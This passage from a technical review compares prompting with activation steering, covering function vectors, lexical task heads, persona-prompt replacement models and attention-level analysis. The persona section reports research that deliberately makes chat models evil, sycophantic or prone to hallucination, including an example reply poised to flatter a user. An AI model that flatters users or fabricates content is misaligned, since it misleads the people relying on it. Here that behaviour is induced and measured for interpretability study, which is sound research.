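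The right standard for comparing a prompt's shift with a steering vector depends on which tokens the researcher measured. For a shift at the last token before the answer, the closest comparison is between steering vectors from that position, which have cosines of 0.32–0.44. If the steering vector comes from the tokens of an answer instead, even two steering vectors might have a cosine as low as 0.07. The layer matters too. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which examines whether a model's written reasoning reflects what its answer depends on, reports cosines of 0.72–0.91 between vectors from different sets of questions in Gemma 3 12B. A vector from another set, extracted at layer 3, aligned with none of them.

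Ha and colleagues' empathy vectors captured 3% of the squared persona shift, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.17 between the shift and the best combination of the vectors. However, they measured the vectors and the shifts at different tokens and on different texts, so even two vectors for the same behaviour might not have had a higher cosine.

Researchers could establish the standard directly by extracting several vectors for the trait, each from a different format, and reporting the cosines between them alongside the cosine with the prompt's shift. Averaging over questions also affects the comparison. A prompt's shift on a single question is best compared with the activation differences of single questions, whose average cosine with their own steering vector was only about 0.5 at best. Vectors for unrelated behaviours, extracted in the same formats, would still be needed as the lower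 baseline.

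## Demonstrations and instructions for the same task

A prompt can set a task with worked examples (demonstrations), such as "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", or with an instruction, such as "Write the opposite of this word". Braun and colleagues found that steering vectors built from examples point in quite different directions from those built from instructions for the same behaviour. Function vectors allow a closer comparison because researchers build them from the outputs of individual attention heads, and so can check whether the model uses the same heads for both kinds of prompt.

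### How to extract a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, first tried a simpler method on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. They averaged the hidden state at the last token of many antonym prompts with examples, and added this average to the hidden state for a new word without examples. When they added it at layer 12, the model produced the antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger vector, they looked for the heads that pass on information about the task:

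1. Run the model on antonym prompts with correct examples, keeping only prompts that it answers correctly. For each head $j$ in layer $\ell$, compute the average output at the last token, $\bar a_{\ell j}$.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, as in "hot: small, big: cold, clean:". The prompt no longer shows what the task is, and the probability of "dirty" falls.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ recovers:

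$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_{\ell j} := \bar a_{\ell j}) - P(y \mid \tilde p).$$

4. Repeat this for every head, average the scores over many prompts and tasks, and select the heads with the highest scores. For GPT-J, these were 10 of 448.
5. Add up the selected heads' average outputs on the antonym prompts. The sum is the antonym function vector.
6. Add the vector to the hidden state at the last token of a prompt without examples, about a third of the way through the layers.

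CIE stands for causal indirect effect. The selected heads are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ.

Across six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and French translation, function vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, while averaged hidden states raised it only to 9.5%. In Llama 2 70B, function vectors raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly when it sees ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary text. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the antonym of x in 67.7% of cases with the vector and 0.3% without it.

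Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) independently reached a similar result in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They concluded that a model compresses the examples into a single task vector, which then determines how it processes the query. A task vector is usually the whole hidden state at the arrow after the query word (as in "clean →"), whereas a function vector contains only the output of selected attention heads. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, a model given an instruction would need another way to arrive at the same vector, because an instruction contains no examples to combine.

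### Adapting the method to instructions

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from both demonstrations and instructions. To get instructions, they gave Llama-3.1-405B examples of each task and asked it to write prompts for a smaller model. For each task and model, they kept the five instructions that worked best, such as "Create an opposing term" for antonyms.

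Step 2 requires an uninformative version of the prompt, but an instruction has no answers to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues replaced the instruction with unrelated tokens, a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for another task, each with about the same length and the same probability under the model. "Create an opposing term" might become "Based in Toledo" or "Change to past state". They averaged each head's score over the three kinds of replacement and over short and long instructions.

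They applied the method to about 50 simple tasks and 12 models with one to eight billion parameters, and studied four Llama models most closely. In each model, they selected the top 20 heads for each kind of prompt. The table gives the models' accuracy without any vector.

| Model | Query alone (%) | Instruction and query (%) | Ten shuffled examples (%) | Ten correct examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
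| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 15 | 71 | 15 | 75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 11 | 83 | 19 | 79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 13 | 77 | 20 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 8 | 85 | 18 | 85 |

Adding an instruction vector to the query alone raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The vector therefore carries a good deal of information about the task, but much less than the written instruction does. Demonstration vectors worked better when added to shuffled examples, the setting used to find their attention heads. Each kind of vector did worse in the other's setting, and instruction vectors lost more accuracy. Adding both vectors at the same layer gave higher accuracy than adding either alone in three of the four models. The exception was the base 8B model, where the layer chosen in advance worked poorly for the vectors.

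### How many heads the two kinds of prompt share

The 20 heads selected for demonstrations and the 20 selected for instructions had 7 in common in each 3B model and 4 in each 8B model. Two random sets of 20 would share 0.6 heads on average in a 3B model and 0.4 in an 8B model. Important heads tend to cluster in the same layers, which would raise the overlap expected by chance, but probably not to 7. The models therefore use partly overlapping sets of heads for the two kinds of prompt, as Davidson and colleagues conclude.

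They also tested each set of heads with the other kind of prompt. For each set of 20, the table shows the average increase in the probability of the correct answer, in percentage points, from replacing the output of a single head.

| Model | Demonstration heads, with examples | Instruction heads, with examples | Instruction heads, with instructions | Demonstration heads, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
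| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

The best heads for examples have two to five times the effect of the best heads for instructions, so the information from an instruction seems to be spread over more heads. A cut-off at 20 heads may therefore miss many of those the model uses to follow instructions, including some that it also uses for examples. Reporting the overlap at several cut-offs would show how much the low counts depend on this choice.

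Davidson and colleagues also built hybrid vectors, using one kind of prompt to choose the heads and the other to compute those heads' average outputs. Both hybrids did worse than ordinary function vectors, but combining instruction heads with outputs from examples usually lost less accuracy than the reverse. Vectors built from the least important heads had no effect, so the choice of heads matters. Davidson and colleagues infer that instructions use heads that play a minor role in learning from examples, and that the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions.

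The table supports this asymmetry only in absolute terms. Instruction heads add 0.29–0.41 points when the prompt has examples, and demonstration heads add 0.10–0.27 when it has an instruction. But the best heads for examples also have much larger effects than the best heads for instructions, so these figures are not directly comparable. Instruction heads achieve 16–25% of the best heads' effect with examples, while demonstration heads achieve 28–50% of the best heads' effect with instructions, so the demonstration heads transfer better by this measure. The evidence that the two sets of heads differ is much stronger than the evidence about which set is more general.

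### Whether two vectors carry more information than one

If an instruction and a set of examples produced exactly the same representation of a task, their function vectors would point in the same direction, and adding one to the other would change only its length. Davidson and colleagues therefore take the higher accuracy with both vectors as evidence that each contains information the other lacks.

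To check whether the vectors' combined length alone could explain the gain, the researchers added the same vector twice. In some models and settings, this worked about as well as adding one demonstration vector and one instruction vector, or even better. The doubled vector compared less well when the researchers tested it in the other prompt's setting, or when they added vectors at the layers where those vectors worked best. So length explains part of the gain but probably not all of it.

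Even a gain beyond doubling is compatible with a single shared direction. Suppose the two vectors are $v_D = g + r_D$ and $v_I = g + r_I$, where $g$ represents the task and $r_D$ and $r_I$ are irrelevant parts, perpendicular to $g$ and to each other and $k$ times as long as $g$. The cosines with $g$ are

$$\cos(v_D, g) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}, \qquad \cos(v_D + v_I,\, g) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2/2}}.$$

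For $k = 1$, adding the vectors raises the cosine from 0.71 to 0.82. The sum would then be a less noisy estimate of one direction, which doubling a single vector can't provide. The noise is unlikely to come from sampling, since each average covers 100 prompts. It more plausibly comes from the prompt format, for example from a prediction that more examples will follow. One could test this explanation by adding two vectors from different example formats and scaling the result to the length of the mixed sum. If this helps as much as adding one vector of each kind, the gain probably comes from averaging.

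Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, ruled out vector length as an explanation more cleanly in Idefics2, a model that accepts text and images. They made one task vector from an instruction and another from five text examples, and used each to replace the hidden state in a prompt that contained only an image. The two worked about equally well. Their average did 18% better than the vector from examples, and its accuracy varied less between samples. Extra length can't explain the improvement, because an average is no longer than the longer of the two vectors. Luo and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes up for a biased choice of examples, while the examples clarify the form of the answer. The experiment can't distinguish the first suggestion, which is a version of the noise argument, from the second, which implies that the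 vectors contain different information.

The low overlap in heads also doesn't establish whether the directions match, because all heads write to the same residual stream and different heads can add the same vector to it. Davidson and colleagues found that the shared heads' outputs under examples and under instructions became more similar in later layers. The cosine between the two complete function vectors would be more informative.

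### Base and instruction-tuned models

Instruction vectors worked much better in instruction-tuned models than in base models, whereas demonstration vectors worked well in both. Davidson and colleagues examined when instruction vectors improved in OLMo 2, a model family with public versions from several stages of training. The vectors improved after training on examples of good answers, and again after training on preferences between answers. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference.

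However, the base version of OLMo 2 already follows the written instructions almost as well as the final version, with 82% accuracy compared with 84%. It must therefore rely largely on mechanisms that the extracted vector does not capture. The function vector seems to capture only part of how a model represents an instruction, particularly before instruction tuning.

The selected heads were also at different depths after tuning. In base models, the heads selected only for instructions were several layers deeper on average than the demonstration heads, but in tuned models they were at almost the same depth. The number of shared heads stayed the same. When Davidson and colleagues added a tuned model's instruction vectors to its base version, accuracy rose nearly to the tuned model's level in three base models, so these models could use the vectors even though their own were less effective.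 In the Llama-3.2 base models, the vectors had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy.

### Later searches for a shared representation

Selecting heads differently gives much more overlap. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) converted the output of each head into the words it makes most likely. They called a head a lexical task head if, in at least 10% of the prompts, one of its top ten words described the task. For antonyms, these heads made words like "opposite" and "reverse" more likely. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of these heads across 17 tasks. In the same model, Davidson and colleagues found that instructions and examples shared only 4 of 20 function-vector heads.

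Some of the agreement may come from the selection rule, because Yang and colleagues used the same list of words for both kinds of prompt. A head could also copy the word "city" from a prompt such as "The capital city of Japan is". But copying can't explain why the same heads favour "cities" after examples that contain only the names of countries and capitals.

Activation patching gives stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues inserted the heads' average outputs, at various strengths, while the model processed prompts that contained only the query. Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects, while outputs from a related task did not. Patching recovered 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. The heads also tended to produce stronger outputs on prompts that led to correct answers, and increasing the strength corrected some failures.

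The two studies are compatible because lexical task heads are mostly not the heads that produce function vectors. A model could name the task in the same way for demonstrations and instructions but carry it out with partly different heads.

Prompts can share heads without producing vectors that point in the same direction. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) used prompts with examples in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. Patching across formats identified the same function-vector heads, but the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly perpendicular.

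Antonym vectors also had different effects depending on the format of the examples they came from. Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translation and ended with "salty". The vector from open-ended English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French examples made the beginnings of French antonyms more likely, and the one from multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Other heads represented the antonym relation more consistently across formats, but vectors built from them steered more weakly and had little effect when the prompt contained no examples.

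In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) support the distinction between instructions and examples with another method. They trained an adjustable gate on each head to find out whether that head helps with a task, interferes with it or is irrelevant. They concluded that following instructions and learning from examples rely on separable mechanisms. But they also found that a model contains several small groups of heads that are each sufficient for a task. Two selection procedures could therefore find different heads even if neither prompt depends on only one group. Disabling the demonstration heads while the model follows an instruction would test whether following the instruction requires them.

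### Using one vector in place of a prompt

If two prompts for the same task use partly different heads, no single function vector can represent what prompting does. A vector that matches the effect of examples may miss much of what an instruction does, even when both prompts lead to the same answer. A vector could still capture what they share, such as the output of the lexical task heads. Researchers who compare steering with prompting therefore need to test several kinds of prompt before drawing conclusions about prompting in general.

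A vector can also have a different effect from the instruction that produced it. Luo and colleagues gave Idefics2 an image, a question and a conflicting instruction. When they put the instruction in the system prompt, the model attempted the new task in 9% of cases for questions about the image and 6% for creative tasks such as inventing a book title. When they inserted the instruction's task vector instead, the rates were 36% and 65%. Much of the difference is probably because the system prompt competes with the question for the model's attention, whereas the vector replaces the hidden state just before the answer.

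## Persona prompts and steering compared token by token

A persona prompt shapes a whole reply, unlike a function vector, which usually acts on one token just before a short answer. A comparison between persona prompts and steering therefore has to cover every token of the reply. Heyman and Vandeputte did this in three chat models with three to eight billion parameters, using prompts that make a model evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. They measured how far a prompt moves the hidden state at each token and layer, then trained steering methods to reproduce those shifts.

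### Writing a prompt as a steering intervention

The hidden state under an added prompt always equals the state without it plus the shift the prompt causes. Any prompt therefore counts as activation steering, but with a vector that may change at every token and layer. Heyman and Vandeputte ask how much they can simplify this intervention before it stops matching the prompt.

They use both the accumulated shift $p_{\ell,i}$, which includes everything the prompt has contributed up to layer $\ell$, and the local shift, which isolates what layer $\ell$ itself takes from the prompt. Let $H$ be the prompted states of all tokens after layer $\ell-1$, and let $\tilde H$ be the same states, except that the added prompt's own tokens have unsteered values. If $F_\ell$ is the computation of layer $\ell$, the local shift at token $i$ is

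$$q_{\ell,i} = F_\ell(H)_i - F_\ell(\tilde H)_i.$$

Token $i$ enters the layer in the same prompted state in both terms, so the effects of earlier layers on that state largely cancel. Information that reaches token $i$ through other words of the question or reply also largely cancels.

The accumulated shift reduces to constant steering under two assumptions. The one-direction assumption is that the shifts at a layer all lie along a single vector $z_\ell$, so that

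$$p_{\ell,i} = c_i\, z_\ell$$

for some number $c_i$ at each token. The equal-strength assumption is that $\|p_{\ell,i}\|$ is the same at every token. If both hold, and the shifts don't point in opposite directions at different tokens, adding one fixed vector reproduces the prompt's effect exactly.

### Which tokens and layers a prompt moves

At layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt for sycophancy moves some tokens of the reply a long way and barely affects others, so the equal-strength assumption is clearly false. Heyman and Vandeputte saw similar variation for other traits and models. The large shifts tend to occur at sentence boundaries and at what they call branching points, where the reply could become more or less sycophantic. In one example, a user complains that traditional holidays have become too commercial and asks whether the model agrees. A reply that has reached "In fact, I" could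 then flatter the user or disagree.

They describe this pattern from individual replies and don't count how often each type of token has a large shift, so the role of branching points is less certain than the variation between tokens. When Kowalski and colleagues told models to think about a word while copying a sentence, the shift was also strongest at punctuation.

In each of the three models, layers that affect many tokens alternate with layers that add almost nothing locally except at the first few tokens of the question. Outside these low-contribution layers, the same tokens tend to receive the largest shifts at every depth.

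This pattern may explain why steering works best at certain layers. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer used for single-layer steering was the last one with a large local shift, or the one right after it. The accumulated shift also starts to level off around there. A vector added there can replace most of what the prompt has contributed, and many layers remain to act on it. However, the nine cases are far from independent, because the patterns hardly differ between traits and the steered layer was layer 16 in seven of the nine.

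### What a constant vector averages away

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, give a mathematical account of what a constant vector can capture. Within one transformer layer, they can reproduce the effect of an instruction exactly by giving each token its own update, which they compute from the attention output with the instruction minus the output without it. The single vector that best approximates these differences, in the sense of least squares, is their mean. The same holds for prompt-induced shifts $p_1, \dots, p_n$ at one layer. With $\bar p$ as their mean, the error that remains is

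$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|p_i - \bar p\|^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|p_i\|^2 - \|\bar p\|^2.$$

This error can be large even if the one-direction assumption holds perfectly. Suppose a prompt moves one token in ten by 10 units and the rest by 1 unit, all in the same direction. The mean shift is 1.9 units, and applying it to every token leaves 67% of the average squared shift unexplained. A constant vector 5 units long would produce only half of the prompt's shift at the strong tokens, yet it would move the other tokens five times as far as the prompt does. Constant steering must therefore be either too weak where the prompt acts most or too strong nearly everywhere else, which is one plausible reason it makes replies incoherent.

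Heyman and Vandeputte consider the one-direction assumption plausible because earlier work found single directions that control behaviour, but they don't test it separately. Cheng and Kriegeskorte have evidence against it for instructions that ask different questions about the same input. When a prompt asks for a story's emotion instead of its topic, the hidden states of stories with the same emotion form tighter groups. Adding one vector to every state can't do this, because it leaves the distances between states unchanged. The simplest map they fitted that nearly recovered the new grouping was a general affine map, which can mix dimensions as well as shift them. Their result concerns the last input token across many inputs, though, and a persona prompt may not need to regroup its inputs this way.

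### A replacement model with a strength for each token

Heyman and Vandeputte's alternative keeps a single direction per layer but lets the strength vary. Their prompt steering replacement changes a hidden state $h$ to

$$h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w^\top h + b).$$

Here $z$ is the steering vector, and $w$ and $b$ define a small probe that computes the steering strength for each token from its unsteered state. The experimenter sets the overall strength with $\alpha$. If the probe's output is zero, the token's state doesn't change.

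The design uses a probe on each token's state because that state determines how much attention the token gives to the prompt, and so might predict how far the prompt would have moved the state. In the learned model, $w$ roughly replaces the information in the prompt that the token's state would otherwise be matched against.

Where the probe is active and $\alpha = 1$, the replacement is a simple affine map:

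$$h + (w^\top h + b)\,z = (I + z w^\top)\,h + b\,z.$$

The term $bz$ is ordinary constant steering. The matrix $zw^\top$ has rank one, so it can stretch or compress differences between states only along $z$. The replacement is therefore more flexible than a constant vector but much less flexible than the general affine maps that Cheng and Kriegeskorte needed.

Heyman and Vandeputte trained the replacement using the questions and opposed instructions from the standard recipe for trait vectors. The model wrote ten replies for each of 100 combinations of question and trait-eliciting instruction. They kept only coherent replies that showed the trait, then ran the model on each reply twice, once with its instruction and once with the replacement instead. Training minimised the squared difference between the two sets of hidden states. They also tried training the replacement to make the prompted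 reply as likely as possible, regardless of whether the hidden states matched.

The single-layer version steers at one layer, but its training loss covers that layer and all later ones. The all-layer version has a separate vector and probe at every layer, all trained together. Heyman and Vandeputte also trained constant vectors with the same objectives to separate the benefit of varying the strength from the benefit of training.

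### Relative error on sycophantic replies

They then measured how closely each method reproduces the prompt's accumulated shift, using sycophantic replies to new questions in Llama-3.2-3B.

The single-layer methods intervene at layer 16, where their errors are above 1, so they match the prompt less well there than no steering does. The error falls below 1 in later layers. By layer 26, the shift from a constant vector has begun to vary between tokens in much the same pattern as the prompt's shift. Heyman and Vandeputte think the later layers partly return the model to its normal way of processing.

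The prompt's shift also grows with depth, which could lower the relative error even if later layers correct nothing. A steering shift of 3 units in exactly the same direction as the prompt's shift has a relative error of 2 when the prompt's shift is 1 unit long, but only 0.7 when it is 10 units long. The drop below 1 is therefore weak evidence that later layers correct the intervention, and the changed pattern across tokens is better evidence.

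The spike at layer 16 has at least two possible causes. First, a vector strong enough to affect the reply overshoots at tokens that the prompt hardly moves, and dividing by the tiny prompt shift makes the error there enormous. Second, the loss for the trained methods sums squared errors over layer 16 and all later layers. The prompt's shifts are longer in later layers, so training can lower the total loss by improving the match there, even if the match at layer 16 gets worse. The spike therefore doesn't show that a single direction can't match the prompt better at layer 16.

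Steering at all layers gives much lower errors, even with constant vectors. The replacement model has the lowest error. From layer 10 onwards, using it in place of the prompt changes the hidden states less than rewording the prompt for the same trait does.

This comparison favours the replacement, however, because the five instructions it is measured against are the positive instructions from the recipe for its training data. Suppose each instruction's shift is the sum of a component $g$ that all five share and a component $r$ of its own. Suppose also that the individual components are perpendicular to one another and equally long. Two instructions would then differ by $\sqrt{2}\,\|r\|$, but a model that learned only $g$ would differ from each of them by $\|r\|$. Its error would be 29% lower than the difference between two instructions because it represents their average. Measuring the error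 against a newly written instruction would be fairer.

The low error is still good evidence that a simple intervention can imitate a persona prompt throughout most of the network. But it doesn't confirm the assumption that the accumulated shift points in the same direction at every token. The replacement adds a separate vector at each layer, and the model's computations transform what earlier layers added, so the total shift can point in different directions at different tokens.

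### Trait scores at equal coherence

Stronger steering usually increases the trait but makes replies less coherent, so comparing methods at an arbitrary strength can be misleading. Heyman and Vandeputte used a language model to score coherence from 0 to 100, then adjusted each method's strength until the steered replies were as coherent as the prompted ones. The table gives the average trait score at that strength for the three traits.

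| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Replacement model, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Replacement model, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, training the vector to match the prompted states adds about 20 points, letting its strength vary adds about 25, and extending the replacement to all layers adds about 22. So constant strength is only one of several reasons the usual difference-in-means vector does so much worse than a prompt.

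The benefit of varying the strength also depends on the setting. When steering covers all layers, varying the strength adds 5 points in Llama-3.1-8B and almost nothing in Qwen, and subtracts 3 points in Llama-3.2-3B. A constant vector at every layer can probably work without this variation because the model's later computations redistribute the effect between tokens. On AxBench, which covers 500 concepts in each of two Gemma models, single-layer constant steering and the single-layer replacement score almost the same in the larger model when both learn from prompted states (0.903 and 0.900 on a scale from 0 to 2). The prompt's strength clearly differs between tokens, but imitating that variation isn't always necessary to reproduce the prompt's effect on the reply.

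The replacement sometimes beats the prompt, which is unsurprising because it was trained only on replies in which prompting had worked. Even when it scores higher, its answers can be worse in ways that coherence doesn't measure. In the smaller Gemma model, the all-layer replacement scored 0.871 on AxBench, compared with 0.731 for prompting, but its answers were less relevant to the question (1.43 against 1.76).

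Other work is more favourable to constant steering. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, steered 14 models towards or away from five broad personality traits. They built difference-in-means vectors from short first-person statements such as "I like to see the best in others", so extraction involved no instruction to show the trait. They kept increasing the steering strength until the text stopped being fluent, rather than trying a few fixed strengths. The best constant vector beat an established prompting method in 11 of the 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%.

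Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies measured their results. Blas and colleagues judged fluency with a classifier trained to recognise grammatically acceptable sentences, but a grammatical reply can still make little sense. In their sample of steered text, an essay on *Finding Nemo* portrays the father fish, Marlin, as a sadist who enjoys his son's suffering, and later calls him Martin. They also trained the trait classifiers on the same statements they used to make the vectors, which may favour steering over prompting. However, their search over steering strengths shows that some earlier comparisons may have missed the strength at which a constant vector works best.

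A prompt and a vector that match on one score can also differ on others. Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, had Llama-3.1-8B play 100 people described in a survey dataset. In one condition, the model wrote about a time when it felt grateful, then answered questions about its feelings. In another, it skipped the writing task and received a constant vector made from people's written answers to that task. Self-rated gratitude rose with the vector's strength and matched the effect of the writing task at about 2.7 units. But at 2.5 units, the vector already raised a related feeling, moral elevation, above its level after the writing task. Even the weakest vector had a larger effect than the writing task on feelings of lacking control.

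Fan also ran the steered version of the questionnaire without any vector. Leaving out the writing task raised fatigue as much as writing about a loss of control did. Without this baseline, readers could easily have attributed that increase to the vector. A vector for being in control also lowered the simulated people's desire for predictability, on which the writing task had no reliable effect. Fan measured only answers, so such side effects can't be traced to particular hidden states, but one would expect them if the vector also moves the state in directions that the prompt doesn't.

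### Formatting instructions that need more than one direction

The replacement works less well for formatting instructions. Heyman and Vandeputte tested 12 types of instruction from the IFEval benchmark, such as avoiding commas, giving a title or writing in capital letters. A script checks whether each reply follows the instruction.

| Method (percentage of instructions followed) | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
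|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Constant vector, one layer, trained on replies | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| All-layer replacement, trained on hidden states | 48.8 | 61.2 | 54.1 | 71.3 |
| All-layer replacement, trained on replies | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Instruction and constant vector, one layer | 78.9 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 91.5 |
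| Instruction and replacement, one layer, trained on replies | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

For several types of instruction, training hardly reduced the difference between the steered and prompted states. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that one direction per layer can't represent what the prompt does in these cases. This seems reasonable, because many formats require different actions at different points. To put a whole reply in quotation marks, for instance, a model has to open them at the first token and close them at the last. A probe can change the strength of the steering between these two tokens, but not its direction at a given layer.

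Part of the failure occurs because five of the 12 types need a detail such as the number of sections, and a single vector for "multiple sections" doesn't contain that number. Without these five types, the gap between the prompt and the all-layer replacement trained on hidden states shrinks by more than half in all four models, but the prompt still does better by 2 to 9 points.

Training on the replies instead of the hidden states raised accuracy in all four models, with the largest gain in Phi-3-mini, from 48.8% to 69.0%. This objective doesn't reward matching the prompted states, so the steered model can follow the format through different computations than the prompted model uses. The fact that a steering method produces an instructed format is therefore weak evidence about how the instruction itself works.

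The method replaces single instructions, not full system prompts, according to the lay summary for the conference version by Heyman and Vandeputte. Mazzawi and colleagues use a more flexible replacement, computing a vector and a full matrix for each layer and building both into the weights. In Gemma 3 1B, this perfectly matched an instruction to add or multiply numbers after ten examples. But the model named the right capital city in only 47.6% of cases, compared with 79.0% with the written instruction, so greater flexibility doesn't guarantee a match either.

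### Steering a model that already has the prompt

If prompts and steering push hidden states in some of the same directions, adding steering should help when the prompt alone is too weak. Stolfo and colleagues reported in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* that steering improves performance even when the instruction is already in the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte tested nine steering methods in four models, and adding steering to the prompt raised accuracy in 35 of the 36 combinations. The replies often became slightly less coherent. For example, the single-layer replacement trained on replies lowered coherence from 81.5 to 75.5 in Mistral but only from 94.8 to 94.6 in Gemma-2-9B.

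Blas and colleagues got a similar result for personality traits. Combining prompting and steering beat either method alone in 13 of 14 models, by 5.6% to 21.9% over prompting alone and by 3.3% to 26.7% over steering alone.

These gains don't show whether the two methods share a mechanism, because a vector could help either by continuing the prompt's movement in the same direction or by acting through a separate route. The constant vectors in the table are more informative because their effect depends on the instruction. In Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B, they have almost no effect by themselves but raise accuracy by 6 to 7 points when the instruction is present. The prompt may bring the model close enough to following the format that a small further change is enough, or the vector may strengthen a computation that only the instruction starts. Repeating the prompt or stating it more forcefully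 would be a useful comparison, since a gain of the same size would suggest that the vector adds little beyond emphasis.

### Similar activations from nearly unrelated vectors

The all-layer methods had low errors, but their learned vectors may not represent what the prompt does at each layer. Heyman and Vandeputte compared vectors from different methods for sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B. The all-layer replacement and all-layer constant vectors had low cosine similarity with each other, even at layers where both methods closely matched the prompted states. Vectors from single-layer methods were nearly perpendicular to the all-layer ones.

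It makes sense that single-layer vectors differ from all-layer ones, because a single-layer vector has to supply the whole effect at once, while each all-layer vector supplies only part of it. It is more surprising that the all-layer methods disagree with each other. Heyman and Vandeputte attribute this to joint training, which also adjusts each vector to suit later layers.

The small size of each layer's contribution probably also matters. If one layer adds a tenth of the accumulated shift, a method with a relative error of only 0.1 before and after that layer could misestimate the layer's contribution by up to twice its size. So two methods could both closely match the total shift but add unrelated vectors at that layer. In layers where the prompt contributes almost nothing, a faithful vector would have a length close to zero, so its cosine with another vector would mean very little.

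A low cosine between a learned vector and another steering vector is therefore weak evidence that the prompt acts along different directions, as it was for Braun and colleagues' vectors from different prompt formats. A vector that helps reproduce the prompted states may also point in a direction that the prompt doesn't use at that layer. To find out what a prompt does at one layer, Heyman and Vandeputte recommend replacing only that layer's local shift and leaving the prompt in place everywhere else. The other layers would then contribute as usual, and the learned vector could not make up for errors elsewhere in the network.

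## Matching a prompt's effect on attention by steering

Heyman and Vandeputte trained a steering method to imitate prompts and then measured how closely it matched them. Zhu and Zhu instead use the equations of attention to work out when adding a vector to a token already in the context can have the same effect as adding a new prompt token. Their main result is a theorem about a single attention head, which they follow with tests in real models.

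### What an added token does to one attention head

In the attention formula, $q = W_Q h$ is the query of the token being updated, and $k_j = W_K h_j$ and $v_j = W_V h_j$ are the key and value of token $j$ in the context. The query and key together set the attention weight, and the value is the information that token $j$ contributes. Before the final multiplication by $W_O$, the head's output is

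$$o = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{q^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

A prompt adds terms to both sums. *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) rearranges the result for learned prefixes, and the same algebra holds for ordinary words:

$$o_{\text{prompt}} = (1-\lambda)\,o_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,o_{\text{added}}.$$

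Here $\lambda$ is the share of attention that goes to the added tokens, and $o_{\text{added}}$ is the output the head would give if the context contained only those tokens. The prompt therefore shifts the output by $\lambda(o_{\text{added}} - o_{\text{original}})$. This shift varies from word to word because $\lambda$ depends on the query.

### One steered token in place of two

Suppose the prompt is a single token $p$, placed after the last input token $t$. To reproduce its effect without adding it, Zhu and Zhu change $t$ so that it contributes as much to both sums as $t$ and $p$ would together. This gives two conditions:

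$$w_t' = w_t + w_p, \qquad v_t' = \frac{w_t v_t + w_p v_p}{w_t + w_p}.$$

They meet the second condition by moving $h_t$ part of the way towards $h_p$. This also changes the key, but usually not by the right amount. They correct the key with a vector $z$ that has no effect on the value ($W_V z = 0$) but does change the match with the query. The full displacement is

$$r = \frac{w_p}{w_t+w_p}(h_p - h_t) + c\,z,$$

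with the number $c$ chosen to satisfy the first condition. The theorem requires only that a suitable $z$ exists. This is easy to satisfy in a single head, because a value matrix that reduces 4,096 numbers to 128 leaves thousands of directions that don't affect the value.

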